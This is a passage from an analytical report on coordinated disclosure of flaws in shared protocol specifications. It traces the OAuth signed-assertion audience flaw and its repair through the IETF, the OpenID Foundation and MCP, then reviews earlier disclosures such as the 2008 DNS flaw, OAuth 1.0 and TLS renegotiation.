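Even with careful procedures, a larger embargo is more likely to fail. If each party independently has a 1% chance of leaking before publication, an embargo with *N* parties holds with probability 0.99 to the power *N*. Similarly, if each vendor independently has a 95% chance of having its fix ready by day 90, all *N* vendors are ready with probability 0.95 to the power *N*.

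| Vendors | Embargo holds | All are ready by day 90 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 5% |
| 200 | 13% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* uses a one-in-a-thousand chance that each party leaks, which gives an embargo with 1,000 parties a 37% chance of holding. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the flaws in the logging library Log4j and believes it missed others. At the same leak rate, an embargo with 1,643 parties would hold 19% of the time. These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody has good data on how often companies leak.

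In these examples, late vendors are a bigger problem than leaks. For a 90% chance that all 50 vendors are ready by day 90, each would need a 99.8% chance, which is unrealistic. But there is a 96% chance that at least 45 will be ready by then. A coordinator can protect most users on time by setting a date and helping the slowest few vendors, because waiting for the last one will usually take too long. Counting users instead of vendors would be better still, since one of the five late companies might have half the customers.

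Real vendors aren't independent. If all 50 are waiting for the same SDK and can adopt its fix in a day, they will be ready or late together, and the chance that all are ready may be close to 95%. This is one advantage of a vertical case over a horizontal one. Leaks can be linked too, for example when an attacker breaks into a mailing list that everyone uses.

A shorter embargo also makes a leak less likely. If the risk of a leak is the same every day, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 45 raises the chance of no leak among 50 parties from 61% to 78%. Telling only 25 of them for the full 90 days would have the same effect. CERT/CC considers a shorter embargo the more reliable of the two remedies, because vendors that have to write a fix often can't be left out. However, fewer vendors will be ready in time. If each vendor had an 80% chance of being ready at 45 days, ten of the 50 would be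 late on average.

### The dispute over early notice

CERT/CC says its goal is to give all affected vendors as much information as possible, as soon as possible. But each additional vendor told increases the risk of a leak, which is a reason to tell only a few. Those few gain an advantage over their competitors, because they can have a fix ready on publication day, when the others are just starting work.

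The argument for favouring large companies is that they can protect the most people. One unofficial tracker, cited earlier, attributed about 65% of the MCP server installs it could measure to ten packages. If a flaw lay in how servers were built, telling the makers of those ten packages would cover most of the measured installs. If each maker had a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, there would be a 90% chance of keeping it secret. Telling 200 makers would cover more installs, but the embargo would probably fail. A similar argument applies to cloud and network companies, even if they have no fix to write. CERT/CC sometimes tells them early when they can block attacks before the fix is ready, or when the flaw threatens the systems that distribute the fix.

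The companies left out, and their customers, have reason to object. CERT/CC asks how one would choose which service providers to notify, but offers no general answer. Customers who notice that only the largest suppliers are ever ready on publication day have a reason to switch to them, so selective notification can strengthen the companies it favours. FIRST also recognises that a vendor may deliberately keep information from its peers for competitive advantage. It recommends that vendors join trusted networks, such as vetted mailing lists, which helps speed up coordination but leaves newcomers dependent on existing members.

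Contracts are a partial solution. CERT/CC suggests that vendors in a supply chain consider binding agreements to keep the flaw secret, but doubts that one agreement could usually cover them all. A small company may not have a lawyer to read the agreement in time. CISA also warns vendors against imposing blanket non-disclosure agreements, which can stop researchers from ever publishing.

The fairest workable rule would probably give early notice of a flaw only to companies that have to write a fix and those that can block attacks on many other people's systems. The steward should publish the rule and take applications in advance, since nobody can argue fairly about the list while a flaw is still secret. Somebody would still have to decide how many people's systems count as "many", and companies just below that threshold would be left out.

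### The case for publishing sooner

*Full disclosure* means publishing all the details of a flaw without waiting for a fix. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 4% followed this practice and 92% used some form of coordinated disclosure. The main objection to full disclosure is that attackers can typically develop an attack faster than vendors can write a fix and users can install it.

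Supporters of full disclosure reply that attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the victims in the dark. They can also point to the evidence, discussed earlier, that disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. Whether they are right in a given case depends on a few quantities:

- *q* is the probability that attackers already know about the flaw.
- *g* is the harm they would then do each day in secret.
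- *h* is the harm that attackers would do each day once everyone knows, if users took no precautions.
- *m* is the share of that harm that users can avoid by taking precautions.
- *T*₁ is the number of days until the fix if the finder publishes at once, and *T*₂ is the number if the finder waits.

Ignoring leaks and the time users take to install the fix, publishing at once does less harm when

(1 − *m*) *h* *T*₁ < *q* *g* *T*₂.

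Suppose that *h* is 100, *g* is 40, and publication halves the time to a fix. If there is a 20% chance that attackers already know about the flaw, publishing at once is better only if precautions avoid more than 84% of the harm. If attackers certainly know, precautions need to avoid only 20%. This is why the guides recommend secrecy at first, but not after someone observes an attack. The choice also depends heavily on whether users have a workaround. Users can switch off an optional MCP feature for a month without much trouble, but a company whose staff depend on agents can't easily switch off the authorization system.

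The argument for short embargoes depends mostly on *q*, because each extra week gives someone else time to find the same flaw. CISA makes this point about long embargoes, and AI tools strengthen it by making flaws easier to find. A flaw in a specification is especially hard to keep secret, since anyone can read the text and the steward must eventually change it in public. Some bodies accept this from the start, including the IETF, which handles flaws in its own standards largely in public.

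## What do standards bodies do when the flaw is in the specification?

The IETF normally discusses flaws in its standards on a public mailing list, so there is often no embargo. The OpenID Foundation (OIDF), whose identity protocols build on the IETF's OAuth framework, has closer ties to the companies that use its work. It commissions researchers to look for flaws and tests products against its specifications. In September 2024, researchers reported a flaw that affected both bodies' specifications. The people who repaired it kept an unusually detailed record. MCP now follows the corrected rule when machines connect with no user present.

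### The IETF's public procedure

In its guidance on reporting vulnerabilities, the IETF directs most finders to a public mailing list. The choice of list and the form of the repair depend on the status of the document that contains the flaw.

| Document | Where the finder goes | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| RFC from a working group that still exists | The group's public mailing list | An erratum, an update or a whole new document |
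| RFC from a group that has closed | A group that maintains older protocols, if there is one | An erratum if the problem is minor; otherwise a new group, or an update that an area director sponsors |
| Draft that a working group has adopted | The group's public mailing list | A change to the draft |
| Draft that no group has adopted | The authors | Whatever the authors decide |

An *erratum* is a published correction that can fix a mistake in the wording but shouldn't change what the community meant when it approved the document. If a rule is unsafe as intended, someone has to write a new document and take it through the usual reviews and approval.

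People who find a flaw but don't know where to report it can write to a private IETF address. The IETF's security area directors, who oversee its security work, read the messages and promise their best effort. The address has no public archive, but the directors may pass the details on to a public list, leaving out the reporter's identity on request.

This openness suits an organisation that has little contact with the users of its standards. The IETF has no formal means of reaching the companies that implement them, certifies no products and pays no bounties. Without a list of vendors, it would struggle to run an embargo like those CERT/CC coordinates. A public mailing list also informs all vendors at once, which avoids the dispute over early notice, but it informs attackers at the same time. That does little harm if the flaw is in a draft that hardly anyone has adopted, but it could do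 a great deal if banks have relied on the standard for years.

The IESG, which approves IETF standards, asked for comments on the guidance in October 2020. Its *Call for Community Feedback* (2020) said the text described current practices, "albeit ones that may not be consistently applied". The private address was the only new part of the guidance.

Eliot Lear replied that researchers don't want to learn the IETF's internal structure just to report a flaw. Lear wanted the private address to be the main point of contact, and thought guidance that needed a flow chart was too complicated. Lear also wanted the guidance to open by thanking researchers, and suggested sending them a T-shirt or a mug. Danyliw (2020), who had sent out the call for the IESG, agreed about the thanks in *Call for Community Feedback* and conceded that Lear's version was closer to common industry practice. But Danyliw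 thought Lear's version would redefine the IETF's culture and process for handling such information, which would require a full discussion and a deliberate consensus. The IESG only wanted to explain existing practice to newcomers.

Lear seems to have influenced the tone somewhat. The guidance now opens with a welcome and soon mentions the private address, for finders who don't know which list to use. Its detailed steps still call that address a last resort and list it last of ten. Danyliw had a point, since people trust the IETF partly because they can watch it make decisions. But the guidance still has no procedure for keeping a dangerous flaw private while vendors prepare their fixes.

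### What the OpenID Foundation does differently

The OpenID Foundation's best-known protocol, OpenID Connect, lets people sign in to one service with an account from another. The foundation also publishes FAPI, a stricter set of rules that banks use to share customers' data with other companies' apps. When a specification is nearly final, the foundation engages researchers to analyse its security, according to the foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (2025).

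In a *formal analysis*, researchers build a mathematical model of the protocol that includes dishonest participants. They define a security goal, such as preventing attackers from obtaining a token for an honest user's data, and try to prove that the protocol achieves it. The point where a proof fails may reveal an attack. Formal analysis is a good way to find specification flaws, because ordinary product testing treats the specification as correct. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) carried out the first extensive formal analysis of OAuth 2.0. The same three researchers identified the mix-up attack described earlier.

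A proof covers only what is in the model, though. *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (Jones, 2026) includes FAPI 1 among the specifications the foundation has had analysed, yet FAPI 1 was also on the list of those needing repair after 2024. Michael Jones co-wrote several of the affected specifications and helped lead the response, so his presentation is first-hand but not disinterested.

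The foundation also runs certification tests, which help it reach vendors and give it some influence over them. If it corrects a test, products that follow the old rule stop passing. But the tests can also entrench a mistake. In October 2024 Filip Skokan, an expert on these protocols, pointed out that the foundation's tests accepted a practice that the fix would have to restrict.

### How a rogue server borrows an app's identity

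When an application asks an authorization server for a token, it often has to prove its identity. One method, private_key_jwt, uses a *signed assertion*. The application writes a short statement in JSON Web Token (JWT) format and signs it with a private key. The server checks the signature with the matching public key, which the application has registered. The statement includes the application's client ID, an expiry time and an *audience*, which identifies the server that should accept it. Without an audience, anyone who received the assertion could try to use it at another server.

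The IETF's rules for these assertions, RFC 7523, allowed applications to use the server's *token endpoint*, the web address where they collect access tokens, as the audience. An application that deals with many servers usually gets this address from a file each server publishes about itself. The application can check one entry in the file, the *issuer identifier*, which is the server's name, but it has no direct way to check that the other addresses belong to the same server.

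The IETF's *Minutes interim-2025-oauth-04* (2025) record that Joseph Heenan explained the attack using a financial example in which one bank turns malicious. Suppose a budgeting app connects to an honest bank and a rogue one. In outline, the attack goes like this:

1. The app has the same client ID and the same signing key at both banks. If apps can register automatically, the rogue bank can arrange the first condition itself, by giving the app the ID that it already has at the honest bank.
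2. The rogue bank publishes a file about its authorization server. The file gives the rogue bank's real name and its own address for starting a request, but lists the *honest* bank's token endpoint as its own.
3. A customer connects the app to the rogue bank. The app sends the details of the request to the rogue bank's address, together with a signed assertion. For the audience, it copies the token endpoint from the file.
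4. The rogue bank now holds an assertion addressed to the honest bank. It presents the assertion there before it expires. The signature is genuine and the audience is correct, so the honest bank treats the rogue bank as the app.

The flaw is in the specification, because the app and the honest bank both followed it. Heenan pointed out that the honest server does not detect the attack.

The attacker can then impersonate the app. The assertion is enough to get a token if the honest server issues tokens to apps without involving a user, but the attacker has to take further steps if a user must give consent.

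The attack also probably needs at least two addresses where the app presents assertions. If the app used them only at the token endpoint, the false entry would make it send the assertion straight to the honest bank, and the rogue bank would never receive it. The attack also shouldn't work if the honest bank requires a TLS certificate that matches the client ID. In open banking, someone would have to register a bank or take control of one, which is much harder than setting up a website.

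### Choosing between three repairs

The researchers, Tim Würtele, Pedram Hosseyni and Ralf Küsters of the University of Stuttgart, suggested two possible fixes within three days of reporting the flaw. There was a third by the time specialists from both bodies met privately at an IETF meeting in Dublin on 5 November 2024. Jones lists the arguments for and against each.

| Repair | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
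| The audience is the server's issuer identifier | One clear name per server; several newer specifications already used it | Some software must change; systems without issuer identifiers need an alternative |
| The audience is the exact address that receives the assertion | Works without issuer identifiers; fits part of the existing guidance | Some software must change; each server has many names; may fail if servers share an address |
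| A new field identifies the destination | Its designers can define it freely; the description of the audience can stay as it is | All software that uses the method must change; the new field duplicates the audience's purpose |

Any of these changes would normally stop the attack on the budgeting app. If the audience were the issuer identifier, the assertion would carry the rogue bank's own name, which the app has checked, so the honest bank would reject it. If the audience were the exact address, the assertion would be valid only at the rogue bank's address for starting requests. A new field could hold the same information.

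The group chose the issuer identifier. When several authorization servers share an address, the exact address may not identify which of them should accept the assertion. The third option would have forced every vendor to change its software, including those whose products were already safe. The main argument against the issuer identifier was that some systems might not have one. Jones considered this unlikely for applications that deal with several servers, and only those applications are at risk.

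It took longer to establish who had to make the repair. The honest bank could not solve the problem just by refusing any assertion that wasn't addressed to its issuer identifier. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27370*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, a malicious server could also trick applications into using another server's issuer identifier as the audience. The rogue bank would only have to list the honest bank's issuer identifier as the token endpoint in its own file. An app that still copied that entry would produce an assertion that even a strict honest bank accepted.

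The app therefore has to change. Skokan stressed this on a working group call in January 2025, after a vendor asked how to announce an update to its authorization server. He said there was no need to rush the server changes and admitted that someone should have explained this better. Brian Campbell had commented that the server changes "only kinda help flush out clients" that were doing the wrong thing. The honest bank can be attacked through other companies' apps but can't fix them. Company C in the file-store example would be in the same position if it ran the authorization server.

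The order of updates also matters. In *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication*, which specifies the fix, Jones, Campbell and colleagues (2026) warn that how well old and new software work together depends on which side has been updated.

| | Server with the old rules | Server that enforces the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| **App with the old rules** | Works, but attackers can exploit it | May stop working |
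| **App with the new rules** | Works safely | Works safely |

Updating the apps first avoids failures and removes the danger. A server that enforces the new rules first may lock out honest customers' apps without stopping the attack.

### Five months before the public notice

The researchers found the flaw while analysing a late draft of OpenID Federation, which helps organisations that have had no direct dealings to trust each other's software. They emailed Jones on 20 September 2024, and he told the draft's other authors the same day. One of them, Giuseppe De Marco, argued for keeping the flaw private at first because it affected so many specifications.

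On 2 October Jones told the people who wrote the other specifications known to be affected. The next day Heenan told key staff at the foundation and identified the open finance and open insurance systems that might be vulnerable. A day later Hosseyni found that the flaw also affected a protocol for approving requests on a separate device. The eventual list of documents that might need changes had eleven entries, six from the IETF and five from the foundation.

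The two bodies could coordinate quickly because the same people worked in both. Jones and Chuck Mortimore, for example, had co-written both RFC 7523 and OpenID Connect. The group never had to rely on the IETF's private address or post to its public list. This overlap was lucky, or at least specific to this field. A researcher who finds a flaw in an IETF standard whose authors have retired or changed jobs may have no one like Jones to contact, and the IETF warns that the contact details in its documents may be out of date.

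The foundation published its first fix on 24 October, 34 days after the report, in a new draft of OpenID Federation that changed the audience rule without explaining why. On 2 December it made a similar change to FAPI 2, again without explanation. In November and December the group privately sent a description of the flaw to vendors and to organisations that used FAPI, and by the end of December some suppliers of OAuth software had updated their libraries.

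Changing a public specification without explanation is risky. Anyone could compare the old draft with the new one, so the flaw would stay secret only as long as nobody saw why the change mattered. This change was easy to overlook because replacing several permitted names with one looks like tidying up. But it looked that way to honest developers too, so they had no reason to hurry, which is the usual drawback of silent fixes. The private warnings solved this problem for companies on the group's list, but the foundation says that millions of applications use OpenID Connect, and nobody could have warned all their developers privately.

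The group told the IETF's OAuth working group about the flaw on a special call on 27 January 2025, 129 days after the report. A chat log kept by the IETF (2025) shows that Jones shared a link to the description with the words "Please do not post publicly". Jones and colleagues published their proposed change to the standard the same day. The researchers gave a talk about the flaw at a workshop in Iceland on 10 February. The foundation published its notice on 25 February, after the flaw had been partly public for 29 days.

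Vendors had trouble deciding what to tell customers in that period. On the call, Joseph DeCock asked how to explain a forthcoming release of an identity server. Jones suggested saying that the release fixed a security vulnerability but not describing how to exploit it, which would require some trust from customers. Heenan suggested saying that the update was for compatibility with FAPI, which was true but hid the reason to install it promptly. Jones's answer was better, because customers could judge the urgency without learning how to carry out the attack.

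Jones concluded that the group had disclosed the flaw responsibly and that "implementations and deployments were updated before disclosure". The foundation was more careful in its notice, stating that "some ecosystems" had updated their deployments and that it knew of no attacks using the flaw. Both statements could be accurate for organisations in contact with the foundation. There is no count of the applications that still followed the old rule when the notice came out.

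Even so, the private period probably did more good than an immediate post to the IETF's list would have. The organisations with the most to lose could be identified and contacted, and they needed weeks to change their software. A few months of secrecy was also less risky because an attacker would have needed control of a bank in those systems. The case for secrecy would be weaker if anyone with a website could carry out the attack.

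### One flaw, two CVEs

CVE identifiers usually belong to products, but this flaw was in published documents. It received two identifiers, one for each standards body:

- **CVE-2025-27370** covers the method as OpenID Connect defines it.
- **CVE-2025-27371** covers the IETF's rules for signed assertions.

Both have a medium severity score of 6.9 out of 10. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-27371* (2025), the score reflects an attack that works over the network and needs no existing privileges, but is complex and requires a user to do something. A successful attack has a high impact on data integrity and a low impact on confidentiality. A general score like this can't account for how an individual company uses the method. The flaw is harmless to an application that deals with only one trusted server, but could be serious for one that connects to any server it encounters.

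The record came from MITRE, a US non-profit that assigns CVE identifiers, not from either standards body. It doesn't settle which documents are affected. The foundation's notice names RFC 7521 and RFC 7523, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27371* adds three more that "may" be affected. The working group eventually updated four of those five and left out the fifth because it already recommended the right audience.

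An identifier for a specification is useful mainly as a shared name. A bank can use it to ask a supplier whether its product is vulnerable, and researchers, vendors and databases can use it to refer to the same description. It is less useful to a company that relies on automated scans, which typically look for particular versions of installed software. A specification isn't installed, so the company may get no alert unless each vendor publishes an advisory for its own product. The OpenSSL case described earlier suggests that this could miss some users.

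### Why the standard took 25 months

After the public notice, the IETF still had to publish its revised standard. The editors expected this to go quickly, but the standard was still unpublished after 20 months when Jones reviewed the work in May 2026. The IETF's mailing list archive shows that the RFC Editor announced it as RFC 10070 on 7 November 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Private work, up to the working group call | 20 September 2024 to 27 January 2025 | 129 |
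| Drafting in the working group | 27 January to 17 November 2025 | 294 |
| Final comments, reviews and approval | 17 November 2025 to 4 May 2026 | 168 |
| Editing and publication | 4 May to 7 November 2026 | 187 |
| **Total** | | **778** |

The central rule hardly changed in that time. On the third day, the researchers had proposed the issuer identifier as one of two options. Much of the drafting was about how far to apply it.

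Jones first proposed changes to a long list of documents. On the January call, Campbell warned of "scope creep" and asked for a smaller fix. Another participant wanted to replace all of RFC 7523 so that developers would have one complete text. The group decided in Bangkok to publish only the changes. This was less work for the editors, but developers must read two documents together.

RFC 7523 also allows a signed assertion to serve as an *authorization grant*, which represents permission to obtain a token rather than proof of which application is asking. Jones said on the call that the flaw existed there too but wasn't "actionable", meaning that nobody could exploit it in practice. The group kept a looser rule for grants, which may still use either the issuer identifier or the token endpoint. This avoided breaking software to prevent an attack that nobody knew how to carry out, but it relies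 on that judgement staying correct.

Public review improved the text. An early version required applications to label their assertions as following the new rules, and required the audience to be a single piece of text, not a list with one entry. At a meeting in Madrid in July 2025, participants made many comments about existing software. The next draft made the label a recommendation and allowed the one-entry list, both because of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. Neither original requirement was essential for stopping the attack, and both might have made vendors delay the update. The small private group had worked quickly but missed these problems.

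The benefit of the remaining time is harder to see. According to the IETF (2025) minutes for November, nobody objected when the chair proposed a last call for comments. Reviewers then asked for editorial changes and for the useful warning about mixing old and new software. After the IESG approved the text, it spent another six months with the RFC Editor. Jones's explanation is that progress "fell into the normal cadence" of the IETF. The pressure to hurry probably eased once the best-connected companies were safe.

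For 620 days after the public notice, a developer who followed RFC 7523 could still build a vulnerable application, although the draft fix was available to anyone who knew to look for it. The OpenID Foundation said in its notice that its specifications already included corrections, but Jones reported in May 2026 that the updated version of OpenID Connect was waiting for the new RFC.

The IETF's guide to OAuth security was also out of date when it was published. It was nearly ready in January 2025, and the working group decided not to delay it to add the new attack. One participant argued that the group couldn't hold the guide back every time a security issue came up. That is fair, since the guide contained other advice that people needed, but developers who consulted it found nothing about a flaw the group already knew about. The IETF's supplement, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026),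 describes the attack, but it was still an unfinished draft in July 2026.

A short official warning, attached to RFC 7523 on the day of the public notice, might have prevented much of this harm. An erratum wasn't suitable because the repair changed an agreed rule. The IETF could create a category of security notice that points to a draft repair without presenting it as final. Such notices would need some review, or people could use them to reopen old arguments about a standard, but the review could be much shorter than for a new standard.

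The foundation's approach has the opposite weakness. It could change its drafts and tests within weeks, but this mainly helped people already in contact with it. It has also commissioned a second formal analysis, which began in April 2026 and covers the final version of OpenID Federation, partly to verify that the repair works. The IETF has no routine equivalent, although it benefits from the foundation's work where their specifications overlap.

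### The repaired rule in MCP

MCP uses this method of authentication only in some connections. In the file-store example, an employee signed in, so the assistant needed no signed assertion. A program that runs every night has nobody to sign in for it. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an extension that lets such programs authenticate with either a stored secret or a signed assertion. It recommends the signed assertion, which is short-lived and doesn't require the program to send its signing key. The extension is optional and off by default.

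The MCP project has adopted the fix. In November 2026 its documentation required the issuer identifier as the only audience and cited RFC 10070. The official Python library enforces the same requirement. Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials* still refers to the change by the name of its draft, so the developers apparently didn't wait for the final standard.

Some of the conditions for the attack would be easier to meet in MCP than in open banking. An MCP server specifies which authorization servers the application should use, so an attacker may only need to run an MCP server that someone connects to, rather than a bank. MCP also lets an application identify itself to every authorization server with the same web address. An application that does this and signs its assertions with one key meets the first condition in the bank example. The audience rule is therefore more important for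 MCP than one would expect from the medium severity score.

The Python library has another protection, called *issuer pinning*. The developer specifies which authorization server the program's credentials belong to, and the program will not use them with any other. Without pinning, the program uses whichever authorization server it discovers through the MCP server. Pinning is optional for now, though the library warns developers who omit it, and version 3.0 will require it.

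The difference matters for programs that get their assertions ready-made from another system. The library has a function that returns the same assertion each time, no matter which server requests it. Suppose the assertion is correctly addressed to a legitimate authorization server, but a malicious MCP server directs the program to a rogue one. The program would send the rogue server an assertion that it could use at the legitimate one. The new audience rule can't prevent this because the audience is already correct, but pinning would stop the program before it sent anything. Pinning is even more valuable for a stored secret, which a thief could keep using until someone replaced it.

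The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses authorization grants. In a system for large companies, an employee signs in through the company's identity provider, and the application exchanges the result for a signed grant, which it can then exchange for an access token. The documentation for MCP's TypeScript library bases this last step on RFC 7523, so it falls under the looser rule, which still permits the token endpoint as the audience. If someone finds a practical attack on grants, MCP's maintainers can't rewrite the IETF's standard, but they could immediately impose a stricter rule in their own specification, as the OpenID Foundation did with FAPI 2 almost two years before RFC 10070 appeared.

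## How were earlier flaws in shared internet protocols disclosed?

The private group that handled the OAuth audience flaw had 129 days to work in private, but earlier groups were less fortunate. Five flaws found in older protocols between 2008 and 2023 each forced many companies to change their products at about the same time. They affected the Domain Name System (DNS), OAuth 1.0, TLS, the Wi-Fi security standard WPA2, and DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS.

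### DNS, 2008: a repair that hid the flaw

DNS turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A *resolver*, often run by an internet provider, looks up addresses for its customers and stores the answers for a while. Each question carries a random ID with 65,536 possible values, and the resolver accepts the first reply with the same ID. An attacker could send forged replies, hoping that one with the right ID would arrive before the real reply. If none did, the attacker had to wait until the stored answer expired, which could take a day.

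Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky realised that an attacker could avoid the wait. The attacker can ask the resolver for 1.example.com, then 2.example.com and so on, and each new name gives another chance to reply before the real server does. A forged reply to any of these requests can include a false address for the real site. Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

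Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which maintains the most widely used DNS software. On 31 March, 16 experts and vendors met at a Microsoft office near Seattle. Many had flown in without knowing why (Santa Clara Magazine, *Internet, We Have a Problem*). They agreed that resolvers should send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 64,000 numbered channels on a computer, so that a forger would have to guess the port as well as the ID. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) calculates that an attacker sending 7,000 forged replies a second has an even chance of success within 7 seconds if the resolver uses a single port, and within about 116 hours if it uses 64,000.

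Random ports didn't remove the flaw, but they had practical advantages. A resolver could adopt them without any change to the servers it queried. Some DNS programs had used them for years, so the patch revealed little about Kaminsky's trick. They also protected against every variant of the attack, of which there were probably 15 (Kaminsky, 2008, *Black Ops 2008*). Another proposed patch changed only one character, but it would have made resolvers keep using a site's old name server for up to 95 hours after a change. Kaminsky thought no company would install anything that risked such an outage.

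CERT/CC, which first heard of the flaw on 19 March, had to find everyone else who made DNS software. It contacted roughly 150 vendors in two rounds, according to *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study by a member of CERT's staff. The first message was a survey to find out who had written their own DNS code, and it gave no details of the flaw. The second contained the technical description and the timetable. If each of 150 parties had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, it would stay secret only 22% of the time, so leaving the details out of the first message probably helped.

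CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) lists 91 vendors and shows that 79 of them were notified before the patches came out on 8 July. Most had at least two months' notice, but three had five days. CERT/CC contacted the maker of dnsmasq, a small program common in home routers, the day after publication. The vendors' answers were also patchy. CERT/CC lists 37 vendors as affected and 10 as unaffected, and the status of the other 44 is still "unknown". Force10 Networks first said its products were safe and later corrected itself.

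The patches appeared together on the planned date, after 111 days. Kaminsky then tried to keep the details of the flaw secret for another 30 days so that companies could install the patches. This secrecy was much harder to maintain. System administrators had to decide whether to change a critical service without knowing what the change was for, and the patch didn't work properly with some firewalls. Several researchers suspected a publicity stunt ahead of Kaminsky's conference talk in August. To win them over, Kaminsky told a few of them the details in confidence.

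On 21 July the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess about the flaw. Matasano Security, where one of the briefed sceptics worked, then put a full explanation online. Matasano soon withdrew it, but copies had already spread. Working attack code followed two days later, according to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators and researchers. By 30 July attackers had poisoned an AT&T server, and those affected included the person who wrote the first published attack code. According to Kaminsky's slides, an outsider took about two days to work out the flaw.

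Faber measured how fast people installed the patch and found that 62% of the servers in the study were vulnerable at the start and 25% still were after a month, when patching had largely stopped. Faber concluded that responsible disclosure had worked, because there was little sign of harm during the long private period and a 30-day gap between releasing the patch and publishing the details would have been enough. That seems right about the private period, but the planned gap would not have protected the roughly one quarter of servers that were still vulnerable when it ended.

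The IETF, which controls the DNS standards, had been working on the problem before Kaminsky found the attack. *Measures to prevent DNS spoofing* (Hubert and van Mook, 2006) had proposed ways to make forgery many orders of magnitude harder, and a working group had adopted a draft by Hubert and van Mook (2007) the following January. Hubert held the document back in 2008 while vendors prepared their patches, and it became a standard in January 2009, six months after the patches were released. The final text requires unpredictable ports and gives the odds of success for an attacker who never has to wait. The delay probably improved the standard, since Kaminsky thought the earlier version relied far too much on waiting times.

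### OAuth, 2009: an unexplained shutdown

The flaw in OAuth 1.0 let an attacker obtain someone else's approval. CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) quotes an advisory that describes the attack. The attacker opens an account with a legitimate application, starts connecting it to a service such as Twitter, and saves the link to the approval page instead of opening it. A victim who clicks the link sees Twitter's real approval page, naming a real application, and may well approve. The attacker then completes the connection, which gives the attacker's account at the application access to the victim's data.

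In April 2009, OAuth had not yet moved to the IETF and had no official body to coordinate a response to the flaw, so the large providers did it themselves. *Twitter's official comment on our disabling of OAuth* (Payne, 2009) names Yahoo, Google and Netflix as members of the group. They had agreed to keep both the existence and the nature of the flaw secret until all of them were ready.

Twitter switched off its OAuth service on 20 April, and Yahoo did much the same. This protected users, but it stopped applications from connecting, and Twitter couldn't tell their developers why. The shutdown also strongly hinted at where the flaw was. One developer already had a good idea of this. Dossy (2009), in *Guess it’s time to wait for OAuth 1.1*, had warned the public OAuth mailing list on 17 April about a closely related weakness in how users return to an application after approving it. Dossy suggested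 signing the return address, but others on the list seemed confused by the warning.

The group published its advisory at midnight Pacific time on 23 April and said a modified specification would follow. In the meantime, providers took measures that reduced the danger but did not fix the flaw. Twitter began sending users only to the return address that the application had registered in advance, according to Matt Sanford, who worked on its developer platform. Many providers also shortened the lifetime of unapproved requests to a few minutes, according to notes from an Apache project, which left an attacker little time to find a victim.

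The revised specification, OAuth 1.0a, came out on 24 June, 62 days after the advisory. It required the application to state its return address in its first, signed request. It also added a code that the user's browser carries back to the application after approval, so an attacker who only sent the link never receives it. This was the fastest revision of the five, perhaps because a small group could agree on the text and the large providers had already seen their services break. Adoption was slower. SimpleSAMLphp's *201612-04*, an advisory for a widely used sign-in package, addresses the same attack, and its number dates it to December 2016. It warns that the attacker's access may be persistent.

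### TLS, 2009: found twice

Two computers with an encrypted TLS connection can negotiate new settings for it, which is called *renegotiation*. A website might use this to ask a visitor for a certificate before showing a restricted page. The standard didn't tie the new negotiation to the old one, so an attacker between a browser and a website could open a connection, send the beginning of a request, and then pass the browser's own messages through as if they were a renegotiation. The website would treat everything as coming from one visitor. Ray and Dispensa (2009) showed in *Renegotiating TLS* that this let an attacker insert any text at the start of a conversation. The attacker couldn't read what followed, but could, for example, send half a command and let the victim's browser add the login details.

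Marsh Ray of PhoneFactor, a company that sold sign-in by phone, found the TLS renegotiation flaw in August 2009. In late September, Ray and a colleague, Steve Dispensa, began working privately with a group of vendors through ICASI, a consortium that large technology companies had formed the year before to handle this kind of problem. On 4 November, Martin Rex of SAP described the same flaw on the IETF's public TLS mailing list, apparently without knowing about the private work. Ray and Dispensa published their paper that day. The next day, Cox (2009) announced the flaw's identifier in *CVE-2009-3555 for TLS renegotiation MITM attacks* and credited Ray. Florian Weimer replied within hours that the credit should perhaps go to Rex, the first person to describe the flaw in public.

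The embargo lasted about five weeks, and no vendor broke it. It failed because the people best able to find a flaw in TLS were discussing the protocol on a public mailing list. Members of the private group who read that list could hardly have asked Rex to stop without confirming that he was right.

Vendors had no finished repair, so many of them turned renegotiation off. This worked even if the other side had changed nothing, but it broke sites that relied on renegotiation to ask for certificates. The flaw proved more dangerous than some had assumed. Within about a week, a student showed how to use it to steal Twitter passwords.

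The IETF published the permanent repair, RFC 5746, in February 2010, three months after the flaw became public. Each renegotiation now carries a value computed from the previous one, so both sides can check they have been talking to each other throughout. The RFC's four authors included Ray, Dispensa and a Microsoft engineer, and the private work had given them a head start. Products took longer to fix, and Microsoft's *MS10-049* (2010) explains the company's Windows fix, released in August, nine months after Rex's message.

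### WPA2, 2017: the patch that came early

The IEEE, an engineering association, writes the Wi-Fi standards, and a separate trade body, the Wi-Fi Alliance, certifies products. When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point. The phone installs an encryption key and sets a packet counter to its starting value when it receives the third message. If the access point gets no answer, it sends that message again. Phones used to respond by reinstalling the same key and resetting the counter, but the encryption is safe only if the same key and count are never used together twice. In the KRACK attack, someone within radio range blocks the phone's answer to force a reset, and can then decrypt some of its traffic.

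Researchers had proved years earlier that this exchange was secure. The proofs correctly showed that the key stayed secret, but they didn't cover how often a device might install it.

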